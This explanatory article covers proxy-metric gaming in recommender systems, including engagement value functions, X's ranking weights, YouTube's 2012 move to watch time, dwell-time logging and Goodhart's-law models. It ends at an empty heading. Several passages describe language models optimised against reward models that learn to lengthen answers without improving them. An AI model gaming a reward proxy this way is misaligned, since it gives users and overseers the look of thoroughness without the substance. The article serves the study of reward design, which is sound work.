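# Proxy-metric gaming in recommender systems, and its lessons for rewarding thoroughness in long generated text

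## What a recommender optimises, and what counts as gaming a proxy

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a user from a collection too large to look through, and ranks them. Recommenders choose the posts in a social media feed, the videos on YouTube's home page and the suggestions in an online shop. Their developers want to show users things they will value, but nobody can observe value directly, so the developers rank items by what they can count, such as clicks, likes and seconds watched. Such a count is a proxy, and a system optimised hard for a proxy can raise it without giving users anything more that they value. Developers of language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, face a similar problem. They want long answers to be thorough, but they can't count thoroughness directly either, so they use length, the number of claims and ticks on a checklist as proxies.

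### From billions of items to one feed

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides a recommender's work into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules (moderation). A fast, shallow search then finds items the user might want (candidate generation). Ranking gives each candidate a numerical score, and re-ranking adjusts the order for secondary reasons, such as keeping one source from filling the screen. According to teaching material from Google, candidate generation at YouTube narrows billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, and a typical system then displays around ten items.

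The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, so its feed is the easiest large one to describe. In the design that X (2026) documented in May, one component supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches everyone else's posts for likely matches. A single model then scores the combined pool. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the fuller August release, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. Scoring cuts these to 50, of which 35 are shown. The other 15 are spares to replace posts that fail a later visibility check.

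The model scores a post by estimating how likely a particular user is to take various actions on it. X's May documentation lists fifteen, from liking, replying and reposting to blocking the author and reporting the post. The estimates come mostly from past behaviour. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that they depend on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Individual predictions are poor. Narayanan reports that the chance of a user engaging with a recommended post is below 1% on most platforms and only a little over 5% on TikTok.

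The company cares about something larger than engagement, but according to Narayanan, it predicts engagement because of the feedback available. The platform learns at once whether and how the user engaged with each post in the feed. No single observation can show whether that post made the user more likely to be around next year.

### The value function

The predictions still have to become one number. Most large recommenders do this with a weighted sum, the value function:

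$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{a} w_a \, P(a \mid u,i)$$

Here $P(a \mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ takes action $a$ on item $i$, and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives that action. Unwelcome actions such as reports carry negative weights. Some terms are expected quantities instead of probabilities. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reproduces a leaked TikTok formula that adds a weighted expected playing time to the weighted probabilities of a like, a comment and a play.

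Suppose a recommender is ranking three posts for a feed: a holiday photo, a provocative post and a bicycle repair guide. The probabilities below are invented and higher than is typical on real platforms. Each of the last three columns shows the posts' scores under a different set of weights, listed in the order like, reply, copied link.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(copy link) | Weights 1, 0, 0 | Weights 0.5, 13.5, 0 | Weights 0.5, 5, 20 |
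|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | **0.100** | 0.185 | 0.120 |
| Provocation | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.020 | **0.550** | 0.230 |
| Repair guide | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.088 | **0.445** |

Each post comes first under one set of weights. The posts are the same throughout, and so are the user and the predictions.

The second and third sets of weights borrow from real ones. Twitter published its engagement formula in 2023, the first major platform to do so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. The weights were kept outside the main code because staff changed them so often. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by a developer writing as ernests, gives weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. The example's zero for copied links is an assumption. X added its current production weights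 to the public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Those weights are 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 40 times the like weight for a copied link.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, and that the formula doesn't count likes or reports a post has already received. It therefore rejects a claim that circulated after people compared the report weight of −234 with the like weight of 0.5, namely that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight must be large to matter. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer will report the provocation, its score under the third set of weights drops by 0.234, from 0.230 to just below zero. X's code then maps negative totals to a narrow range just above zero, below every post whose total was positive.

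Employees usually choose the weights by hand. According to Milli and colleagues, they rely on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to the existing feed or a changed one, compares the two groups, and launches the change if the metrics it watches have improved. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each of them five times the weight of a thumbs-up. Internal evidence later indicated that the high weight on the angry reaction had led to more misinformation and toxic content.

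A theoretical answer exists for the simplest case. Milli and colleagues model two producers competing for one user's attention. They call a behaviour value-faithful to the extent that the user performs it more on the better item than on the worse one. If producers do nothing to manipulate the user, the best weight on behaviour $j$ for the user is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{VF}_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

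where $\text{VF}_j$ is value-faithfulness and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the prediction. A behaviour that is twice as value-faithful as another but four times as noisy should therefore get half the weight. The catch is in the numerator. To fill it in, somebody has to know which item the user values more, and that was the missing quantity in the first place.

### Six kinds of metric, four levels of objective

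Platforms record more than clicks and replies. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. It sorts the metrics into six kinds.

| Kind of metric | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether a user chooses to come back | Daily or monthly active users, sessions |
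| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, dwell time (how long a user stays on an item), watch time |
| Quality metric | A score for an item, the same for every viewer, with a clear good or bad direction | Informativeness, toxicity or spam score |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one specific item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about the platform or their own attitudes overall | Satisfaction with the platform |
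| User control | A setting that changes what the user sees later | Follow, block, mute, "see less like this" |

Some of these categories are hard to tell apart. A like counts as engagement rather than a control because other users can see it and it does not directly set what the feed shows. "See less" is a control when it is a button that is always available, but a survey when the platform puts it as a question to a random sample of users.

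The kinds also differ in whether they can be measured for a single item. A click is one user's response to one item, so a model can predict it for each candidate and the value function can include the prediction. Retention is measured for a user over weeks and not for individual posts, so companies that want more of it must look for the engagement weights that produce it. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as an unsolved statistical problem. Experiments large and long enough to be informative can cover only a few combinations of weights, while estimates from ordinary usage data mix the effect of the weights with unobserved differences between users.

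This is one reason a sentence like "the platform maximises watch time" is ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which it could be true.

| Level | Who or what pursues the metric | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | A whole company or team, as its overall goal | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdback objective | A team, usually over 6 to 12 months, against a group of users who did not get its new features | Change in impressions (items shown), active users or quality |
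| Launch objective | The staff deciding whether to release one feature, usually after a test of 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, impressions or quality |
| Value function objective | The ranking formula, for every item it scores | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

A company can have different objectives at different levels. It may rank items by predicted clicks, decide which changes to launch by impressions, and report active users to its investors. Predicted clicks are then a proxy for impressions, which are a proxy for active users.

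### Target, proxy and gaming

The target is what the designer wants more of. A proxy is a measurable quantity that the designer uses in its place. Proxy gaming is a rise in the proxy, caused by optimising it, without a matching rise in the target. Gaming need not be intentional, and it can be partial, as when a change adds a lot of watch time but only a little value.

Whether something counts as gaming also depends on the target. An hour of viewing that the user regrets may be a success for a company whose target is advertising revenue, but it is gaming for one that wants users to be glad they watched. High engagement alone does not show that anything has gone wrong, because engagement carries real information about what people want. Several platforms told the workshop that users on largely chronological feeds spent less time there and came back less often, with effects lasting months or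 years.

Gaming differs from measurement error, and the model of Milli and colleagues helps to show where. They write the predicted level of behaviour $j$ on item $i$ as

$$y_j(i) = v(i) + b_j(i) + \xi_j(i) + e_j(i)$$

The first term, $v$, is the value the user would place on the item on reflection. The second, $b$, is a pull towards the behaviour unrelated to that value, such as curiosity about a headline. The noise $\xi$ comes from estimating on limited data, and $e$ is the effort a producer puts into provoking the behaviour without improving the item.

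If a platform records clicks but never uses them, $b$ and $\xi$ make the record a flawed measure of value, but this is only measurement error, because it doesn't change what anyone sees. If the platform ranks by predicted clicks, items with a large $b$ move up, users see more of them, and clicks rise while average value may stay flat or fall. Optimisation has then turned the existing error into gaming. Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a goal, describes this step. Milli and colleagues use the language of manipulation only for $e$, where a producer acts on purpose. The wider definition also covers the ranking model, which does not act on purpose.

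Fraud puts false entries in the log, such as bot clicks that no user made. The platform can find and delete these entries without changing its objective. Deletion does nothing against a misleading headline, because real people clicked on it and the log is accurate. Fraud and gaming therefore differ in whether the recorded behaviour is genuine, and either can be done in bad faith. Brigading, in which real users agree to report or block a post so that others will see less of it, is harder to place. The reports are genuine actions, which makes this gaming, but the defences resemble those against fraud. Cunningham and colleagues note that some platforms cap the influence of such signals or keep a trust score for each user.

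### Where gaming can start

Gaming can start in the ranking model without anyone intending it. Narayanan's example is adverts that show earwax or toenail fungus. Click rates on adverts are so low that if one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the system counts a success and ignores the people who recoil and press the back button. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) counts clickbait among the earliest recognised cases. Recommenders that ranked by likely clicks rewarded attention-grabbing titles regardless of the content behind them.

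Content creators respond to what the ranking rewards. Advertisers learned to use the disgusting pictures deliberately, and a writer can add a teasing title to an article without changing the text. They can do this without seeing the formula, by watching what spreads. Publishing the formula may make it easier. When X released its ranking code in August, it withheld the systems that predict rule-breaking to avoid helping spammers, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

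The teams judged by a metric are also part of the optimisation. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, describes a selection process that involves thousands of engineers and a great deal of computing power. A team whose goal for the half-year is more watch time might try twenty changes and launch the five that raised watch time in a two-week test. Even if everyone acts honestly, the product moves towards whatever raises watch time within two weeks. Changing the metric may only replace one problem with another. Stray and colleagues warn that switching from clicks to time in the app, a change similar to YouTube's in 2012, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

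### The same parts in text generation

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating such predictions. Developers refine it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. Human readers are too slow and expensive to score millions of answers, so the reward often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human or machine judgements to score texts. It can also come from a language model used as a judge, which follows instructions or a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) to score a text or state a preference between two. If the target is thoroughness, meaning correct coverage, in the needed depth, of what a question calls for, then the score is the proxy and serves as the value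 function. The generator acts as both ranking model and creator, because reinforcement learning changes what it writes, as a creator changes a headline, whereas a ranking model can only choose among items that people have already made.

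## Why strong optimisation separates a proxy from its target

In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people start using them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, trace the better-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In her sentence, "target" means the proxy people pursue, not the goal they hope to achieve by pursuing it.

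The law is a maxim, but there is an argument behind it:

1. On ordinary data, the proxy correlates with the target. Videos that people watch for longer are, on average, videos they like more.
2. Optimising the proxy picks out the items with the highest proxy values, and such items are rare in the ordinary data.
3. A correlation measured across all items does not settle how the few at the top behave.

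The items an optimiser picks may therefore be worth much less than the correlation suggested. How much value is lost, if any, depends on why the proxy and the target differ and how large the differences can get.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can separate a proxy from its target. The recommender examples below are invented.

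In the regressional variant, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors that happen to raise it. Suppose a music service ranks new songs by the average rating from their first ten listeners. The top songs will be better than average, but they will also have had unusually generous first listeners, so their ratings will drop as more people hear them. This effect occurs with every inexact proxy, but it is the easiest variant to tolerate because the top songs are still better than the rest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayesian reasoning as the remedy. The service can adjust each rating towards the average by the amount it expects luck to have contributed.

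The extremal variant occurs when optimisation reaches values where the old relationship no longer holds. Among people who watch for up to two hours in an evening, those who watch more may well enjoy it more. A viewer who reaches twelve hours may have fallen asleep with the app running. Either the designer fitted too simple a curve to the ordinary range, or a different process operates outside it. *Embedded Agency* compares this with extrapolating beyond the data and warns that the change can be sharp, which makes it harder to anticipate than random error in the ratings.

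Causal failures happen when the proxy is changed in a way that bypasses the target. People who start many videos in one evening tend to be enjoying them, since they keep choosing another. If the platform introduces autoplay, the number of videos started rises immediately, even if nobody enjoys them more than before.

The adversarial variant involves another party with different goals. For example, a creator who earns money from watch time can hold back the answer promised in the title until the last minute of the video.

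A ranking model that only selects among existing items can favour items that scored well by chance, or extreme items for which the proxy no longer tracks the target. Causal failure requires something that can change the items or how people use them, as a text generator can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with answer length. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and optimising against it produces longer answers that are no better.

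### How much of the gain is error

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Write the proxy as

$$M = T + X$$

where $T$ is the target and $X$ is the error. Let $T$ follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and let $X$ be independent of it with a standard deviation of 0.75. The correlation between proxy and target is then $1/\sqrt{1+0.75^2} = 0.8$, which most analysts would be pleased with.

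The shape of the error's distribution now matters a great deal. A light-tailed quantity, such as human height, almost never lands far from its average, while a heavy-tailed one, such as personal wealth, occasionally takes enormous values. Formally, a quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. The table compares a normal error with a heavy-tailed one (a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation). Each entry shows how far the selected items lie above the catalogue average.

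| Items kept | Normal error: target | Normal error: error | Heavy-tailed error: target | Heavy-tailed error: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Top 1% | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 14.3 |

With the normal error, 36% of the gain in the proxy is error at every cutoff. Stricter selection always raises the target, but by less than it raises the proxy. With the heavy-tailed error, the error's share of the gain rises from about a third to 98% as selection tightens, and the target falls once selection is stricter than roughly the top 1%. The correlation over the full catalogue is 0.8 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

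*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the contrast by identifying the most likely way for the total of target and error to become very high. Among draws from a normal distribution that land at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one in a hundred reach five. Extreme values of either part are so rare that a very high total most likely comes from a moderately high target plus a moderately high error. With heavy-tailed errors, it is more likely to come from one very large error on an ordinary item.

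Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the target's, the average target value of the selected items falls back to that of the whole catalogue in the limit of strong selection. If the independent error has a light enough tail and the target has no upper limit, the average target value grows without bound.

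For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. At very high cutoffs, the target's share of the selected proxy value approaches

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

where $a$ is the variance of the target, $b$ that of the error and $c$ the covariance between them. Setting $a=1$, $b=0.5625$ and $c=0$ gives the 64% implied by the table. If the target varies more than the error does, a positive covariance lowers the share. They also show that the correlation within the selected group fades to zero even while the target keeps rising, which they call the benign form of the law. A weak correlation among the top items is therefore not enough to show that optimisation has stopped working.

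Strong selection can do harm, not just yield smaller gains. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a target with a ceiling and an error that follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. An item with a low target value needs a larger error to clear the cutoff, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot. The worst of the selected items therefore tend to have the highest proxy values, and the correlation between proxy and target among the selected items turns negative. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping less than a fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of the items can do harm, where $\rho$ is the original correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that fraction is about half. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The results in the table above are less severe because its target has no ceiling, so excellent items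 can still compete with those that have large errors.

### A simulated recommender

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also built a toy recommender in which the error arises from the system's own influence on the user. Each recommendation is a single number. The user has a fixed inner preference of 0.2, but their current preference shifts towards the numbers they have already seen. After each recommendation, the user says whether they want a higher or lower number, and the algorithm moves in that direction by a step that shrinks over time. The algorithms differ only in step size. Each algorithm's score is the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds, which increases as the recommendations get closer to the user's current preference.

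The proxy's one mistake is that it gives the user's inner preference a weight of 50 against past exposure, when the true weight is 5, so it underestimates how easily the recommender shapes what the user asks for. Over 100,000 randomly drawn step sizes, the correlation between the proxy and true satisfaction was 0.8. Yet the step size with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while another in the same sample had a true score of 56,539. Choosing the step size with the highest proxy score therefore lost about 98% of the true satisfaction available.

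El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this simple example is not "compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice". They take it to suggest that designers cannot rule out dangerous over-optimisation, especially where there are feedback loops. The scoring formula is also somewhat suspect. Satisfaction in a single round can reach 100,000 if the recommendation matches the current preference exactly, but a miss of 0.1 cuts it to about 100. Such sharp peaks make large gaps between two versions of the same user more likely, and people's enjoyment of a video is unlikely to be so sensitive to small misses.

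### When the proxy stops rising before the target does

In both the table and the simulation, the proxies are too high for some items. A proxy can also miss value by being too low, and *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a recommender that loses a lot of value this way. In each round, the platform shows two items, and the user picks one or neither. Items are either popular or niche. In the main example, a popular item is worth 1 to every user on average, and picking neither is worth 0. A fraction $p$ of users love niche items and value them at $(1-p)/p$, while everyone else values them at −1. If 1% of users love niche items, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them. Some random variation in each round keeps the choices from being fully predictable.

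Engagement here is the probability that the user picks any item. When niche lovers are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement shows everybody the same two popular items forever. Users then pick something in 84% of rounds, so finding a niche lover's perfect match could raise that user's engagement by at most 16 percentage points. The gain in value could be nearly a hundredfold, but the platform counts every pick equally, however much the user likes the item. It also can't learn who would love niche items, because it never shows them.

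Besbes and colleagues propose a rule called PEAR (Posterior-based Exploration-driven Adaptive Recommendations). It starts by showing the user one popular and one niche item, and after each choice it recalculates the probability that the user is a niche lover. It keeps showing the mixed pair as long as that probability is at least as high as it was at the start. Once the probability drops below that level, the user gets two popular items from then on. PEAR uses the same choices the platform already records, without measuring how much users value the items, but it selects which items to show so that those choices help reveal whether the user is a niche lover.

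The results depend on the discount factor, which is how much weight the platform gives later rounds (at 0, only the current round counts). The figures compare PEAR with showing only popular items, as niche lovers become very rare.

| Discount factor | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in engagement | −10.6% | −1.2% | −0.12% | −0.011% |
| Change in utility | +29.3% | +51.1% | +53.4% | +53.7% |

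Engagement suffers so little because the trial is short and there is always a popular item on the screen. During the trial, the chance of a pick falls only from 84% to 76%. A niche lover would almost certainly take the niche item, so one refusal is enough to end the trial. Other users take it by chance about 9% of the time, so their trial lasts 1.1 rounds on average. For a platform that looks hundreds of rounds ahead, that loss is negligible, while the niche lovers keep benefiting in every round.

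The size of PEAR's benefit depends partly on an assumption. In the model, the rarer niche lovers are, the more each one values niche items, in proportion, so together they always add about one unit of value per user per round. If people with unusual tastes were only a little keener than everyone else, PEAR would gain much less. Besbes and colleagues tested a wider range of distributions for niche value with a second rule, which shows mixed pairs for a fixed number of rounds and then settles on whichever type the user chose more often. In the simulations where niche items had a high value for only a few users, the popular-only policy again produced slightly more engagement but clearly less utility. They describe the model as intentionally simplified. It has one kind of niche, and its users don't tire of items or change their preferences.

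### When optimising a proxy is safe

The calculations also show when a designer can optimise quite hard without trouble. Normally distributed errors that are independent of the target only make the proxy overestimate the target. Even heavy-tailed errors do little harm if the target has a heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show for power laws that the correlation between proxy and target among the top items then approaches 1. For example, if a few songs are loved enormously and the ratings are never off by much, the top-rated song is almost certainly one of those few. Moderate selection also helps. In the table, keeping the top tenth of items works about equally well under both kinds of error.

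The weak point is the assumption that error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but optimisation still stops raising quality beyond a certain point. Items within one standard deviation of average quality get a noisy score, with a standard deviation of 2, and all other items are scored exactly. A score of 8 could come from an item that is truly eight standard deviations above average, which practically never exists, or from an item at the top of the noisy range with an error of three and a half standard deviations, which is rare but far more likely. As the cutoff rises, the selected items cluster near the top of that range, so their average quality levels off at about one standard deviation above the mean. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as zero, but their set-up implies one. Similarly,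 if a recommender scored familiar formats accurately and was erratic only on one kind of mediocre content, that content could fill the top of the feed.

Reward models provide some evidence on the shape of the tails. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to random strings and to chatbot text. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one test on random strings was ambiguous. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed, although scores do not show errors directly. If such errors were also independent of the text's true quality, optimising the scores should have kept improving the text, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that true performance eventually declined with small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors are not independent of quality. Text that scores high by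 mistake may have features that people dislike.

In a review published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the reviewer objects that the set-up is too simplified. The reviewer argues that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy that works in one domain fails in another, and that this failure looks nothing like independent noise. For example, smiling faces indicate happy people until the world fills up with pictures of smiling faces. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* also acknowledges that real training does more than pick high scorers from a fixed pool. The objection undermines the precise figures and any safety guarantee that relies on independence. It does not support the assumption that a high correlation makes a proxy safe, because a change of domain is another way for that assumption to fail.

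The models therefore show that a well-correlated proxy can fail badly, but not how often it does. Engagement still has some value as a proxy, since users come back less often to chronological feeds. A platform cannot measure the tail of the error from its logs, because the error is the proxy minus the target, and nobody recorded the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi call empirical work on the tails of real metrics a key task for future research.

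## Clicks and time spent, and what each fails to measure

Users decide whether to click on a video before watching it, based only on the title, the thumbnail and perhaps the creator's name, so a click reflects what they expect from the video. A log of clicks alone doesn't record whether the video disappointed them. A recommender that ranks by predicted clicks therefore rewards creators for promising more, whether or not they deliver it.

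*News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014), Facebook's announcement of its first measures against clickbait, defines click-baiting as posting a link with a headline that urges people to click but tells them little about what they will find. Because the headline leaves out this information, people have to click to find out whether the article is worth reading. Such posts drew many clicks, so Facebook's feed placed them higher and showed them to more people, who clicked in turn. When Facebook surveyed users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article before they clicked.

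Suppose a platform shows each of three videos about descaling a kettle to 1,000 people. One is a teaser titled "Never do THIS to your kettle". The other two, a clear guide and a rambling one, share a plain title, so they get the same number of clicks. All the figures are invented.

| Video | Clicks | Satisfied viewers | Disappointed viewers | Total watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaser | **100** | 20 | 80 | 80 min |
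| Clear guide | 60 | **48** | 12 | 147 min |
| Rambling guide | 60 | 24 | 36 | **300 min** |

The satisfaction a video yields each time the platform shows it is

$$P(\text{satisfied}) = P(\text{click}) \times P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{click})$$

For the teaser, this is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020, and for the clear guide it is 0.06 × 0.80 = 0.048, more than twice as much from fewer clicks. A recommender that ranks by clicks uses only the first factor, so it puts the teaser on top. To estimate the second factor, the platform needs data on what happens after the click, and the easiest thing to record is how long the user stays.

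### YouTube's change from views to watch time

YouTube had this problem between 2011 and 2012. Cristos Goodrow, who took over its search and recommendation system in early 2011, described it in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). His team valued views above all else and had used machine learning to maximise clicks. Views surged, but the team found that users were hopping quickly from one video to the next. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch and get a man in his living room talking about the fight.

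Goodrow tells a similar story about Wimbledon in YouTube's later post *On YouTube's recommendation system*. A tennis fan who wants match highlights clicks on several videos of people discussing the match before reaching the footage. If that takes four attempts, the system records four views, whereas offering the footage first would have produced only one, so the worse recommendations led to a higher view count.

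On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations, and views fell by about 20% in a day. MediaPost's *As Views Plummet, YouTube Focuses on Engagement* (2012) reported that views had fallen 28% between December and mid-May, and quoted Goodrow's aim that users should "watch more and click less". Part of that decline came before the March change, since Softpedia reported that views began to fall in January, when the site started to shift its focus.

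In August, YouTube gave its reasons in a post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Ranking for views had rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that kept people watching. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found. It also had commercial reasons. YouTube wanted to grow, and although its viewers watched over 4 billion hours a month, the average household watched several hours of television a day. More viewing also meant more revenue for creators and, as Business Insider pointed out, more chances for YouTube to show adverts. The new system suggested videos that would increase the viewer's total time on YouTube, including time spent on later videos.

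Goodrow told Businessworld that most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles began to disappear. He also remembered that a creator whose videos he considered misleading had called to complain about having to go back to work. YouTube reported that total watch time rose immediately and kept rising. Outside figures were mixed. Softpedia reported that the average time per video had grown from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, but that total time on the site had fallen along with views. Later that year, VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* discussed data from the measurement firm comScore showing that time per viewer had increased over the past year.

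Even if YouTube's figures are right, they are weak evidence that viewers got more value, because watch time was the new proxy, and a proxy should rise when a company starts optimising it. The decline in misleading videos is better evidence, because viewers who were promised a fight and got a monologue were clearly worse off. However, the evidence for that decline comes mainly from the engineer responsible for the change.

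YouTube's August post described two opposite ways that some creators had tried to adapt. Some had shortened their videos to raise their retention rate, the share of a video that people watch. Others had lengthened their videos in the hope of collecting more watch time. YouTube warned that both tactics might backfire, because a high retention rate did not help a short video that added little to the viewing session, and a longer video was harder to keep interesting.

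In *A Data-driven Study of View Duration on YouTube*, Park, Naaman and Berger (2016) analysed 1,125 randomly chosen videos and 1,814 individual viewings. In both samples, people watched a larger share of a video when it was shorter, so measuring the share watched favours short videos. Raw watch time instead favours long videos, because they leave more room to accumulate minutes, and correcting for that requires separate methods.

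Watch time soon became a goal for the whole company. According to Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*, YouTube's leaders decided in autumn 2012 to increase it tenfold, to a billion hours a day by the end of 2016. Google (2017) announced that viewers had reached that figure. In February 2026, a lawyer pressed Goodrow about the goal at a Los Angeles trial over whether social media companies had made their platforms addictive to children. Goodrow replied, according to Dawn, "YouTube is not designed to maximize time."

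A company can have a time goal without its ranking formula maximising time alone, so the goal does not prove him wrong. But the goal and the formula were connected. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including staff pay and the design of the recommender. By then, YouTube was looking for a measure of "quality watch time" but had not decided how it would work.

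### How platforms log dwell time

Dwell time, or watch time for video, is meant to indicate attention, but a platform can only record when events happen and calculate the time between them.

A search engine can measure time spent on its own servers. Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, used the time from a click on a search result to the user's next click or query. This includes time the user spent doing anything else in between, and it can't be calculated for the last click before the user leaves. Software on the user's device can record more, such as when a page opens and closes. Park and colleagues used a browser extension to measure how long people stayed on each YouTube page, then discarded visits longer than the video because these probably contained errors. A visit shorter than the video would still have counted as viewing,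 even if the video was paused.

Dwell times also vary with the type of content and the device. Yi and colleagues, working at Yahoo, addressed this in *Beyond Clicks* (2014). They normalised the logarithm of dwell time $t$ within each combination of content type and device:

$$z = \frac{\log t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\log t$ for that combination. Suppose a typical article visit lasts 30 seconds on a phone and 60 seconds on a computer, with $\sigma = 1$ for both. A 60-second visit then scores 0.69 on the phone, where it is longer than usual, and 0 on the computer, where it is typical. Taking logarithms also keeps a few very long visits from dominating the average.

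### From a 30-second rule to Facebook's feed

Search engines used dwell time before social media feeds did. A common rule, which Kim and colleagues trace to work by Fox and others in 2005, counted a user as satisfied with a click if they stayed at least 30 seconds. Treating the first moments separately makes some sense. *Understanding Web Browsing Behaviors through Weibull Analysis of Dwell Time* (2010), as summarised in *Predicting Session Length in Media Streaming* (2017), found that the longer people had stayed on a page reached from a search, the less likely they were to leave at any given moment.

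Kim and colleagues tested how well dwell time predicts whether a single click satisfied the user. They sampled 7,500 queries from a commercial search engine's logs, and human judges estimated from the queries and pages that about 83% of the clicks had satisfied the user. The researchers then balanced the sample equally between satisfying and unsatisfying clicks, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier that used only dwell time was right 56.8% of the time. Another that used query and page information instead was right 73.7% of the time, and adding raw dwell time to it made no significant difference.

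Dwell time became useful once the model compared it with what was normal for similar pages. Kim and colleagues estimated how long satisfied and dissatisfied users stay on pages of a given topic and difficulty. When they added these estimates to the model's inputs, accuracy rose to about 81%. In a larger set of clicks, labelled by whether the user then reworded the query, satisfaction became more likely than dissatisfaction at about 160 seconds on easy pages and at over 200 on difficult ones. These cut-offs come from a balanced sample, so they would be lower on ordinary traffic, where most clicks satisfy. Outside judges assigned the satisfaction labels, or the researchers inferred them from later behaviour, so users never reported their own satisfaction.

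In August 2014, Facebook applied the idea to clickbait by factoring into its feed whether people who clicked on a link spent time away from Facebook or came straight back. El-Arini and Tang describe a second signal, the number of people who clicked compared with the number who liked, commented on or shared the post. Many clicks with little discussion suggested that the article had disappointed its readers.

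In April 2016, Facebook also began to predict how long each user would spend on an article after clicking. According to *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* (Blank and Xu, 2016), Facebook started timing only after the page had loaded, so slow loading did not count as time spent, and it looked at time "within a threshold" to avoid favouring longer articles. Clickbait persisted, so Facebook announced another change that August, which Fortune (2016) called very similar to the 2014 measure.

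The recommender behind WeChat Top Stories, an article feed in the Chinese messaging app, used dwell time to weight clicks. *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation* (2022) assumes that users need a minimum time to get anything from an article and that, after a while, each extra second adds less. Very short visits therefore count for little, and the credit for long ones levels off.

### When more time means less value

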